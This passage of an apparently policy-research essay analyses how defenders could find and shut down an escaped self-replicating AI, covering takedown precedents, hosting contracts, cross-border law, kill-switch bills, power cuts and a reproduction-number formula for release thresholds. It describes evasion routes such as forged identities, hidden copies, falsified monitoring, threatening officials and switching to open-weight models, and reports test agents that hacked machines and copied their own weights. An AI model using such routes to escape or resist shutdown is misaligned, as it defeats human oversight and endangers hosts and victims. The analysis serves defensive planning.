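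An earlier study, *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), found a somewhat longer effect in five years of attack records. After the FBI seized websites and made arrests in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Seizures of single services had only brief effects.

Both studies found that a takedown noticeably reduced activity, which then recovered unless the authorities kept intervening. The studies have to separate the effect of police action from other influences on the number of attacks, such as school holidays, but this broad result is still more reliable than a count of servers.

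### Where the comparison fails

An escaped AI has no operator whom police can arrest. After the 2022 seizures, some operators left the market and customers began to feel less safe. Lumma also declined in the autumn of 2025 after somebody published personal details of people who allegedly ran it. Fear of prison or exposure probably helped reduce these crimes, but it would have no comparable effect on copies of an AI unless people were helping to run them.

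On the other hand, the criminals who rebuilt these networks had lost their servers but kept their skills, contacts and often their money. If defenders disabled every copy of an escaped AI and found its stored weights, nobody would be left to rebuild it. But a single missed copy could rebuild it, and anyone could restart an open-weight model.

Defenders have a hardware advantage because a large AI model needs expensive chips, so copies that lose their machines may have trouble finding others. By comparison, a seized web address costs a few dollars to replace, and password-stealing software can run on almost any office computer. The defenders' advantage shrinks as smaller models improve, and some of Palisade's copies needed only one high-end chip each.

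The four criminal networks also depended on relatively few central servers or web addresses. Emotet's infected computers took orders from a few hundred machines, so the police could stop it without visiting 1.6 million homes. They could also use those orders to make the software remove itself. Copies of an AI that worked independently would have no central server to capture, and might reject an order to uninstall.

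So the return times in the table can't be used to forecast how quickly an escaped AI would return. They do show that finding the hardware once is not enough and that authorities need a way to act again when the target reappears, which requires that someone have the legal power to do so.

### What a hosting provider may do to a paying customer

A hosting provider can often act without a court order. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement, for example, lets the company suspend an account immediately if the customer's use creates a security risk for others, may be fraudulent or could expose Amazon to liability. Amazon can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

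Contracts like this cover an escaped AI that attacks other systems or pays with a stolen card. They also cover one that pays on time and harms nobody, but the provider might then have to give 30 days' notice. In that time, a population that doubled every five days would grow from one copy to 64. The provider could probably find grounds to suspend the customer sooner if it believed a report that the customer had no human owner or had lied about its identity.

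A hacked server is different because the provider's customer is the victim. If the customer is a clinic, closing its account would stop the AI but might also stop the clinic's booking system. In a colocation center, where customers keep their own machines in a shared building, the operator can cut the power and network to a rack but usually can't see what the machines are doing.

Better AI could remove much of the delay at this step. The contract already permits the provider to act, so software could watch for suspicious accounts and suspend the worst ones within seconds. OpenAI is moving in this direction for agents on its own machines and, according to Axios, aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A hosting provider has more reason to hesitate than OpenAI does, because a false alarm would disconnect a customer rather than an internal experiment.

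### Identity rules for cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks must check who their customers are, and to report those who trained certain large AI models. The proposal grew out of two executive orders, one from 2021 on foreign hackers' use of American servers and a second on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, before the department had completed the rule.

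The rule would have helped against an escaped AI. An AI might fail the check, as every model did in the AISI's simulated test in 2025. If it passed, its false documents would give the provider a reason to close the account and might link that account to others opened with similar documents.

But an AI could hire a person to pass the check, take over a verified account, or rent from a provider in a country without such a rule. A company can also be a lawful customer while revealing little about who controls it, so checking its papers isn't enough. A strict rule would need to require providers to identify the person responsible and repeat the check when the account's behavior changed.

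AI makes it easier both to forge documents and to compare applications across a provider's whole customer list. But it doesn't oblige providers to check, and a provider that doesn't verify its customers will not run such a comparison.

### When the intruder has no criminal intent

Police usually need evidence of a crime before a judge lets them search a private computer. A human gang that runs a botnet is committing a crime, but it is less clear whether a crime has occurred when an AI breaks into a server and nobody intended it to.

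The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, repeatedly refers to acts done "knowingly" or "intentionally". Jamaica Gleaner's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, who thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intent to the company that made it. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September 2026 that his agency should concentrate on people who create AI models to commit crimes. Another former prosecutor, Michael Zweiback, said the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

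That debate is mostly about punishment, but it could also affect a search. Since December 2016, a federal court rule has allowed one judge to approve remote searches of victims' hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, so investigators don't need a separate warrant in each. To use the rule, they must be investigating a crime under a section of the same hacking law that requires knowing or intentional conduct.

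In the first days, investigators would probably suspect a human attacker, and the problem might not arise. It could become more serious as they gathered evidence that no human was involved, because that would weaken the legal basis for the search. Better AI tools would help produce that evidence, so they could not solve the problem. Congress could solve it with a law that permits searches for uncontrolled AI systems whether or not anyone has committed a crime.

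### Requests to other countries

Once the search reaches a server abroad, police normally need help from that country. They traditionally send a mutual legal assistance request, which passes through the justice ministries of both countries and often through a foreign court. An AI could move many times before the request is answered. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

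Most of that delay comes from waiting for people to read and approve documents. AI can translate a request and fill in the forms, but the receiving country still has to decide whether the request meets local law. Countries can shorten the process by agreeing on the rules beforehand. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, member countries keep contact points open around the clock and can ask one another to preserve computer records while a full request is pending.

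The European Union went further with rules that took effect on August 18, 2026. A judicial authority in one member state can order a service provider established or represented in another to hand over electronic evidence within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. This is strong evidence that law caused much of the delay, since cutting it from months to hours didn't require better search software.

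However, these orders produce evidence and do not disable servers. They also serve criminal investigations, so an escape in which nobody intended a crime might raise the same difficulty as in the United States. A government outside these agreements can refuse to cooperate. If a country shelters the machines, defenders elsewhere can block some of their traffic and payments but can't easily turn them off.

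### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

Cutting off the electricity is another possible way to shut down an AI if nobody closes the account or answers the request, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and lawfully. Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published the white paper in October, and it covers US datacenters that run American frontier models.

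They describe six responses and put a power cut last, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Response | Who carries it out | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's hardware |
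| Shut down the facility | Datacenter operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised |
| Force others to cut its network links | Network companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses machines abroad |

A power cut would matter most in what the white paper calls a middle-range scenario, where a moderately dangerous AI is running on hardware that people can identify. In a less serious case, the developer or the datacenter would probably deal with the AI. In a national emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

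Colgan and colleagues illustrate the middle range with a medium-sized company that licenses a closed model, retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation center. The model's original developer has no control over the retrained agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new passwords for itself under the company's verified account. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the company false activity records.

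The company is a real customer with a contract, so an identity check would have accepted it. Its own monitoring shows nothing wrong. An outsider would have to notice the intrusions, trace them to the colocation center and persuade its operator or a court to act against a paying tenant. The white paper describes the courts as the realistic route if private companies won't act voluntarily, and a grid cutoff as a weak fallback at best.

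The paper identifies five failure modes that could undermine a shutdown order, including the difficulty of physically locating the AI, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. A running model is harder to locate than one in training, because running it takes much less computing power and many more sites can do it.

Datacenters are built to survive the loss of grid power. In July 2026, a transmission line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, made datacenters there switch to backup power, and demand on the grid fell almost instantly by more than three gigawatts, pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) reports. The same month, the US Energy Department told datacenters on the East Coast to run on their generators during a heatwave to free grid power for air conditioning (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026).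 An official who wanted to stop an AI by cutting its power would therefore have to deal with the generators and their fuel as well as the utility. Switching off the right machines inside the building would be quicker and would leave the other tenants running.

Like Buterin's combined defenses, the six responses may not fail independently, because the failures in the table could also have a common cause. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or tamper with the computers that would carry it out. It could also falsify its monitoring so that nobody saw a reason to act.

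All of this assumes that the AI can't quickly move elsewhere. The white paper concedes that a power cut is unlikely to work if the AI can set itself up at another site faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Palisade's chain of copies took about 54 minutes per machine on easy targets, far less time than most court proceedings take. Better search tools could help people find the building sooner, but they wouldn't settle which official may act or which judge should hear the case.

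### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the ability to shut down a model, including by stopping it from answering and ending users' access to it. Companies would also have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

The Homeland Security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an emergency order, and the order would have to be proportionate to the danger. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours of receiving an order, though the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The company would carry out the order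 itself, and the department would get no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

An order that takes effect before any appeal could save days, but it would reach only some companies. The company must offer outside users an AI that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and the company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from that AI in the previous year.

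The firm in the middle-range scenario would probably fall below the revenue limit. The developer of its base model might be above the limit but has no way to stop the retrained agent. A hosting provider with an escaped copy on its machines would also not be covered unless it met the definition itself. The bill counts a model's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario, so the government could order the developer to act when weights leak, but the bill gives the developer no power over the machine running the stolen weights.

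The definitions might widen, since the department would update them every year and would have to consider how developers make weights available. But no definition could make it possible to recall weights that have been published.

The bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not yet released, and questions whether the bill would reach a similar case. A court might decide that an agent is no longer in a structured test once it attacks an outside company, but the text doesn't settle this.

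As of November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January; otherwise, supporters would have to reintroduce it. A rival Senate bill from John Kennedy, the AI Emergency Button Act, would also require an emergency stop but leave control of it mainly with the developers, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). In California, Governor Gavin Newsom told an expert panel in September to consider kill switches, two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required them, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

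Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, doubts that the government could use such a law fast enough during a real intrusion. He also warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety. His first objection is strongest for an attack that lasts hours. In one that lasts days, as the July attack did, already having the power to order a shutdown could help if the developer refused to act.

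Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. But deciding is also difficult, and Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

An agent's control software can also keep running after the agent loses access to its model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that this software is small, can run on several computers and can switch to another company's model. An order to one developer might therefore interrupt the agent only briefly. Other developers could refuse to serve the agent if they recognized it, but they would need to share information quickly. If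 it switched to an open-weight model on its own hardware, no developer could cut off its access.

### Last-resort measures against a global AI

In the newspaper article that quotes Nguyen, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says that stopping an AI in one building "could be trivially easy", since somebody could cut the power or the internet connection. His preliminary RAND paper examines three options governments could try if an AI had already spread around the world and ordinary measures had failed.

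In the first option, governments would explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area without the blast reaching the ground. It would also disable hospitals, water systems and the communications needed to coordinate a recovery. Some shielded machines would probably survive, and so might a weights file on an unplugged drive. Using this against AIs that were merely a nuisance would be absurd, and even against dangerous ones it could do more harm than the AIs would.

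A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage. It could stop copies from spreading or coordinating, at least temporarily, and it would cut off rented servers from whoever was paying for them. Copies with power and their own hardware could keep running, while many of the defenders' own search tools would stop working. No single office controls the internet either, so governments would have to persuade or compel thousands of network operators to disconnect at about the same time. Segerie's warning about starving cities also applies.

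In the third option, defenders would release specialized AI tools to find the rogue AI and disable it or compete with it for computing power. This is the only one of the three options that better AI would clearly improve, and if it worked, it would do much less damage than the other two. However, the tools would need to spread across strangers' machines faster than the rogue AI. Defenders would also need a reliable way to stop the tools afterwards, because a faulty one would leave them with two escaped systems to remove.

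Law and coordination would delay all three measures. Gruetzemacher argues that if regaining control would be impossible, governments have to invest beforehand in limiting what an AI can attack. Specialized tools would need similar preparation, because entering other people's computers without permission is normally illegal, even to protect them. The uninstallers that police used against Emotet and Qakbot offer a modest precedent. A US court approved the FBI's Qakbot plan in advance, and the uninstaller removed only that known program. A tool that hunted an unfamiliar AI would have to determine what to remove as it ran, which a judge would find much harder to approve in advance.

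## Reading a test result against the strength of takedown efforts

A replication test measures how often an AI can copy itself, and security companies publish figures on how long intruders go unnoticed. Both numbers are needed to tell whether an escaped AI would spread. If each running copy makes p new working copies a day, and defenders take T days on average to remove a copy, the reproduction number is R = pT. The population grows if R is above 1. In the earlier examples, each copy made another every five days, so p was 0.2.

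### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each copy tries to copy itself once a day and that defenders remove it after 10 days on average. If 6 percent of attempts succeed, as with Claude Opus 4 in Palisade's experiment, each copy makes an average of 0.6 new copies before it is removed (R = 0.6), and the population shrinks. If 33 percent succeed, as with Qwen3.6-27B, R is 3.3 and the population grows. If defenders then cut the removal time to 2 days, R falls to 0.66 and the population shrinks, even though the AI is as good at copying itself as before.

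Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use nearly the same arithmetic. In their version, the break-even success rate is the fraction of copies lost in each round of attempts divided by the number of copies each success adds. A population grows if its success rate is higher than that. With one attempt a day, one new copy per success and a tenth of the copies lost each day, the break-even rate is 10 percent.

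The equation also shows how fast the population grows or shrinks. At a 33 percent success rate and a 10-day removal time, the population doubles about every three days, so one copy becomes about 1,000 in a month. At 6 percent, it halves about every 17 days.

Luck matters while there are only a few copies. Even with an R of 3.3, a single escaped copy and all its descendants have roughly a 30 percent chance of dying out, if defenders are equally likely to find a copy on any day. An escape that dies out is therefore weak evidence that defenders could stop the next one.

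### Why laboratory success rates are not p

Nobody knows the real value of p for any model. It depends on how many attempts a copy can make each day and how many succeed outside a laboratory. Palisade's experiment can't show how often an escaped AI could make an attempt, because the researchers supplied every target.

The number of attempts could matter more than the success rate. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiment, so an AI with a long list of targets might make 24 attempts a day. Even if only 6 percent succeeded, R would be 14.4 with a 10-day removal time, and the AI would spread. If the AI instead needed a month to find each suitable machine, R would be only 0.11 even with a 33 percent success rate, and it would die out.

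The success rate would also change outside the laboratory. Real machines have protections that Palisade's targets lacked, which would lower it. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that failures late in a run usually came from file transfers timing out or from a full context window (the limited text a model can work with at once). Better software around the model might fix both problems, and Palisade had not tuned its software for any particular open-weight model.

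Another difficulty is that p and T affect each other, because an AI that attacks more machines gives defenders more chances to notice it. Suppose defenders can detect a copy only through its attempts to attack other machines, and remove it as soon as they do. R is then the chance that an attempt succeeds divided by the chance that it exposes the copy, however fast the AI works. If an attempt has a 33 percent chance of success, R is 0.66 when the chance of exposure is 50 percent and 3.3 when it is 10 percent. Testers could estimate this ratio on a defended network without knowing how many attempts an escaped AI would make each day.

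### How long intruders last

The 10-day detection time that Palisade cited came from a 2024 report by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that attackers went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, thinks the increase probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defenses. If T is 14 days in the worked example, the 6 percent success rate gives an R of 0.84 and the 33 percent rate gives 4.6.

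However, an escaped AI could keep running after defenders detect it. IBM's annual survey of data breaches found that organizations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The survey covered 602 organizations that had a security incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). If an escaped AI lasted the full 247 days, even a 6 percent success rate would give an R of about 15.

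The two sources differ so much partly because they cover different incidents and partly because Mandiant reports a median while IBM reports a mean. A few very long intrusions raise the mean but hardly affect the median. T should be a mean, because a copy that lasts a year makes many more copies than one that lasts a week. Mandiant's 14 days is therefore probably too low, even before adding the time it takes to remove the intruder.

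It may also be too low because some attackers want their victims to know about them. In 14 percent of Mandiant's cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, often through a ransom demand. An AI evading shutdown would be very unlikely to reveal itself this way. The statistics also leave out undiscovered intrusions. But a copy that keeps an expensive chip busy should be easier to notice than a spy who occasionally reads email.

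The closest comparison may be with intruders who want to stay in a network. Mandiant found a median of 122 days before detection, both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs under false identities. An AI that rented servers while posing as a small company would rely on similar deception. With a T of 122 days, the 6 percent success rate gives an R of 7.3.

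Long intrusions also make it harder to find the other copies. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access tool, lasted 393 days on average, while organizations commonly keep activity records for only 90 days. If a copy spread in its first week and searchers found it four months later, the records of where it spread might no longer exist.

For copies on rented servers, the relevant removal time is how long a hosting provider takes to remove a paying customer that turns out to be an AI. None of these figures measures that, and it could be much shorter or much longer than 14 days.

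### What worm research found about speed and coverage

A computer worm is a program that spreads from one machine to another by itself. In July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated similar outbreaks to find how quickly defenders would have to react and how much of the internet they would have to cover. They considered a defense fully effective if it kept the worm to 1 percent of vulnerable machines over 24 hours in at least 95 percent of simulated outbreaks.

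One defense was to block the address of each infected machine. This worked if every network took part and defenders blocked each machine within 20 minutes. Code-Red tried about ten random addresses a second, and about one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so each infected machine found a new victim about every 20 minutes. Blocking an infected machine sooner than that kept R below 1.

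The other defense was to recognize the worm's code in network traffic and block it everywhere. This gave defenders two hours, because a single sample was enough to stop every copy. To do the same with an escaped AI, searchers would need to find a trait that all its copies share, which may be difficult. Palisade's agents moved the weights in several ways, some downloaded them from Hugging Face instead, and they set up the new copies differently each time. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm keeps changing its code, recognizing the code may work no better than blocking one address at a time.

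Coverage mattered as much as speed. Code-Red could still reach more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day when three-quarters of customer networks took part and reacted in two hours. The 40 largest network operators alone could keep infections below 5 percent, because so much traffic passes through them. But against a faster worm that tried 100 addresses a second, even the 100 largest operators could not keep infections below 18 percent, however quickly they reacted. The worm spread through the 0.3 percent of routes between networks that they did not cover.

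An escaped AI would give defenders more time than Code-Red did. The worm was a tiny program that could run on any vulnerable web server, while an AI has to find a machine with suitable chips and move many gigabytes onto it. The coverage results are also less discouraging for slow spread, since the same 100 operators could hold a worm that tried 30 addresses a second to 1 percent. But an AI could choose a small hosting company in a country with few checks, while Code-Red couldn't avoid the big network operators. Signing up the largest cloud companies might therefore help less against an AI than signing up the largest network operators would have helped against the worm.

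### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes there is always another machine to copy to, but few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and an escaped AI would compete for them with their owners and other intruders. If copies pick machines at random, R falls as fewer usable machines remain. Defenders who secured 70 percent of the suitable machines would reduce an R of 3.3 to just under 1, much as vaccinating enough people stops a disease without reaching everyone. But the supply of suitable machines may grow. Palisade notes that its two smallest successful models are no larger than what Epoch AI, a research institute, expects a high-end gaming card to run.

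The formula also counts only running copies. If someone restarts the AI from a stored weights file, R shows whether the new outbreak grows but not how many outbreaks there will be.

Removals may not be independent either. If fifty copies rent servers with the same forged company documents, a provider that catches one may find them all within an hour. The population could then collapse even though its R had been well above 1 until that day. An AI that divided its copies into cells, as Wijk imagined, would lose fewer at a time but would have to build and pay for each cell separately.

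An average removal time can also hide a country where nobody acts. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) studies how unsafe behavior spreads between different kinds of AI agents. It gives each kind its own recovery rate and tracks how often each kind affects the others. The same method works for countries. Suppose copies in a country that shelters them last 200 days and each makes a new copy there every 100 days. R is 2 in that country, so the population there keeps growing even if every other country removes copies within an hour.

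Finally, p might rise as the population grows, because copies can work together. In an invented example from Crawley and Tanaka, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts and needs 20 percent to break even. Doubling the group removes only about 2.4 percent of the remaining failures each time, but a group of about 463 agents reaches 20 percent and starts to grow. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would conclude that the population would shrink. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16.

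They call this a toy theory and do not claim that any existing group of agents is near that point. They assume that one shared success lets every member of the group add copies, and that a large group is no easier to find than a small one. Ngo expected larger operations to attract more attention. If he is right, T would fall as p rose, and the critical group size might not exist. Still, about 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, so a test of one agent or a small group may be a poor guide.

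### A procedure for relative thresholds

A regulator or developer that wants to judge a model against defenders could use the formula in the following way.

1. Name the defenders and the date. "Large cloud companies in the United States and the European Union in January 2027" is specific enough to check, while "current defenses" is not. The defenders should include the slowest ones the AI could realistically choose.

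2. Use a removal time that these defenders have demonstrated. They could place harmless test programs that imitate an escaped AI on their own servers, without warning the staff on duty, and record how long each program lasts. Some of these drills should take place at weekends. A new AI detection tool counts only once it has shortened the times in the drills.

3. Choose containment or eradication. Containment requires an R below 1 everywhere that copies can run. If even a few surviving copies could cause a catastrophe, only eradication is enough, and no removal time that defenders can demonstrate would guarantee it. The relative threshold then works like a fixed one.

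4. Add a margin. In the worm simulations, Code-Red reached 55 percent of vulnerable machines after four hours on average, but in the worst 5 percent of outbreaks it reached more than 80 percent. Moore and colleagues advise against designing for the average outbreak, because such a defense would fail regularly.

5. Retest when either side changes. A new model, better agent software or a much larger group of agents could raise p. A hosting provider that lays off its security staff could raise T. Crawley and Tanaka recommend a new estimate for every generation of models and would increase the number of agents gradually, testing at each size.

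The margin also matters because a population with an R just below 1 can still be large if people keep restarting copies. Suppose they restart ten copies a day and p is 0.33. With a removal time of 2 days, about 59 copies are running at any time. If the removal time rises to 2.7 days, R is still only 0.89, but about 250 copies are running, roughly four times as many.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a replication test that already includes a form of removal. An automated process periodically shuts down some of an agent's services to free up computing resources, and the testers watch whether the agent replicates itself in response. Because this process doesn't search for hidden copies, the test can't show how long removal would realistically take. Replacing the process with a team of searchers would bring the test much closer to shutdown evasion.

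### The months before open-weight models catch up

Being able to withdraw a closed model is much less useful once an open-weight model of similar ability is available. The developer therefore has to estimate how strong the defenders will be by then, as well as how strong they are now.

Open-weight models catch up faster on some abilities than on others. They lagged by four to seven months on the AISI hacking tests mentioned earlier, but in Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4's success rate within about two months of GPT-5.4's release. The comparison is rough, because the two models used different software and Qwen3.6-27B had fewer gigabytes to copy. No open-weight model in the experiment came close to Claude Opus 4.6's success rate of 81 percent.

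Suppose a closed model has a p of 0.33, a government tolerates an R of at most 0.5, and open-weight models will catch up in six months. Defenders have those six months to cut the removal time to a day and a half. If it is 14 days now and halves every year, they will need more than three years. Restricting the closed model would still be useful during the six months, but the government would need a plan for the years after that. It could try to speed up removal, secure more of the suitable machines, or persuade developers not to publish models above a certain level of ability.

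Defenders can use those months only if they know they have them. A developer could immediately share its test results with hosting providers and security agencies, and give them access to the model so they can practice against it before an equally capable one is public.

### Three decisions from the same numbers

The three positions can be compared on the same results, again assuming one attempt a day and a real success rate equal to the laboratory rate. A supporter of a fixed threshold restricts any model that succeeds in at least 20 percent of laboratory attempts. A supporter of a relative threshold restricts any model whose R is above 0.5. A supporter of the alarm also uses 20 percent, but delays the model's release until reviewers have examined it.

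| Success rate | Removal time | R | Fixed threshold | Relative threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 14 days | 0.84 | Release | Restrict | Release |
| 6% | 2 days | 0.12 | Release | Release | Release |
| 33% | 14 days | 4.6 | Restrict | Restrict | Review |
| 33% | 2 days | 0.66 | Restrict | Restrict | Review |
| 33% | 1 day | 0.33 | Restrict | Release | Review |

A relative threshold is more permissive than the others when the 33 percent model faces defenders who remove copies within a day. But when the 6 percent model faces slow defenders, only the relative threshold restricts it. The other thresholds don't take the defenders into account, so they allow a mediocre AI that is dangerous because nobody removes it. A stricter fixed threshold, such as the Beijing rule against any system that can copy itself, would restrict the 6 percent model whether the defenders were fast or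 slow.

If removal takes 2 days, the 33 percent model's population would shrink, so a government that only required an R below 1 would allow its release. With the margin, which lowers the limit to 0.5, the government would wait until defenders were faster.

Supporters of the alarm could reach any of these decisions after the review, because they don't treat copying as the only danger. Reviewers might release the 33 percent model if it can do little harm, even when defenders are slow. They might also restrict it despite fast defenders because it is good at sabotaging its developer's work. Their decision is the hardest to predict from the table, a drawback for a company that wants to know the rules in advance.

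The true value of p could easily be ten times higher or lower than the laboratory rate suggests. If it is ten times higher, every R in the table is above 0.5, and the relative threshold restricts both models in every row. If it is ten times lower, every R is below 0.5, and the threshold permits both models in every row. Until someone measures p against real defenders, the decision under a relative threshold depends mostly on who has to provide the evidence. If a developer has to show that defenders could contain its model, it will have to restrict the model for now, as it would under a strict fixed threshold. If a regulator has to show that defenders couldn't contain it, the developer can release it.
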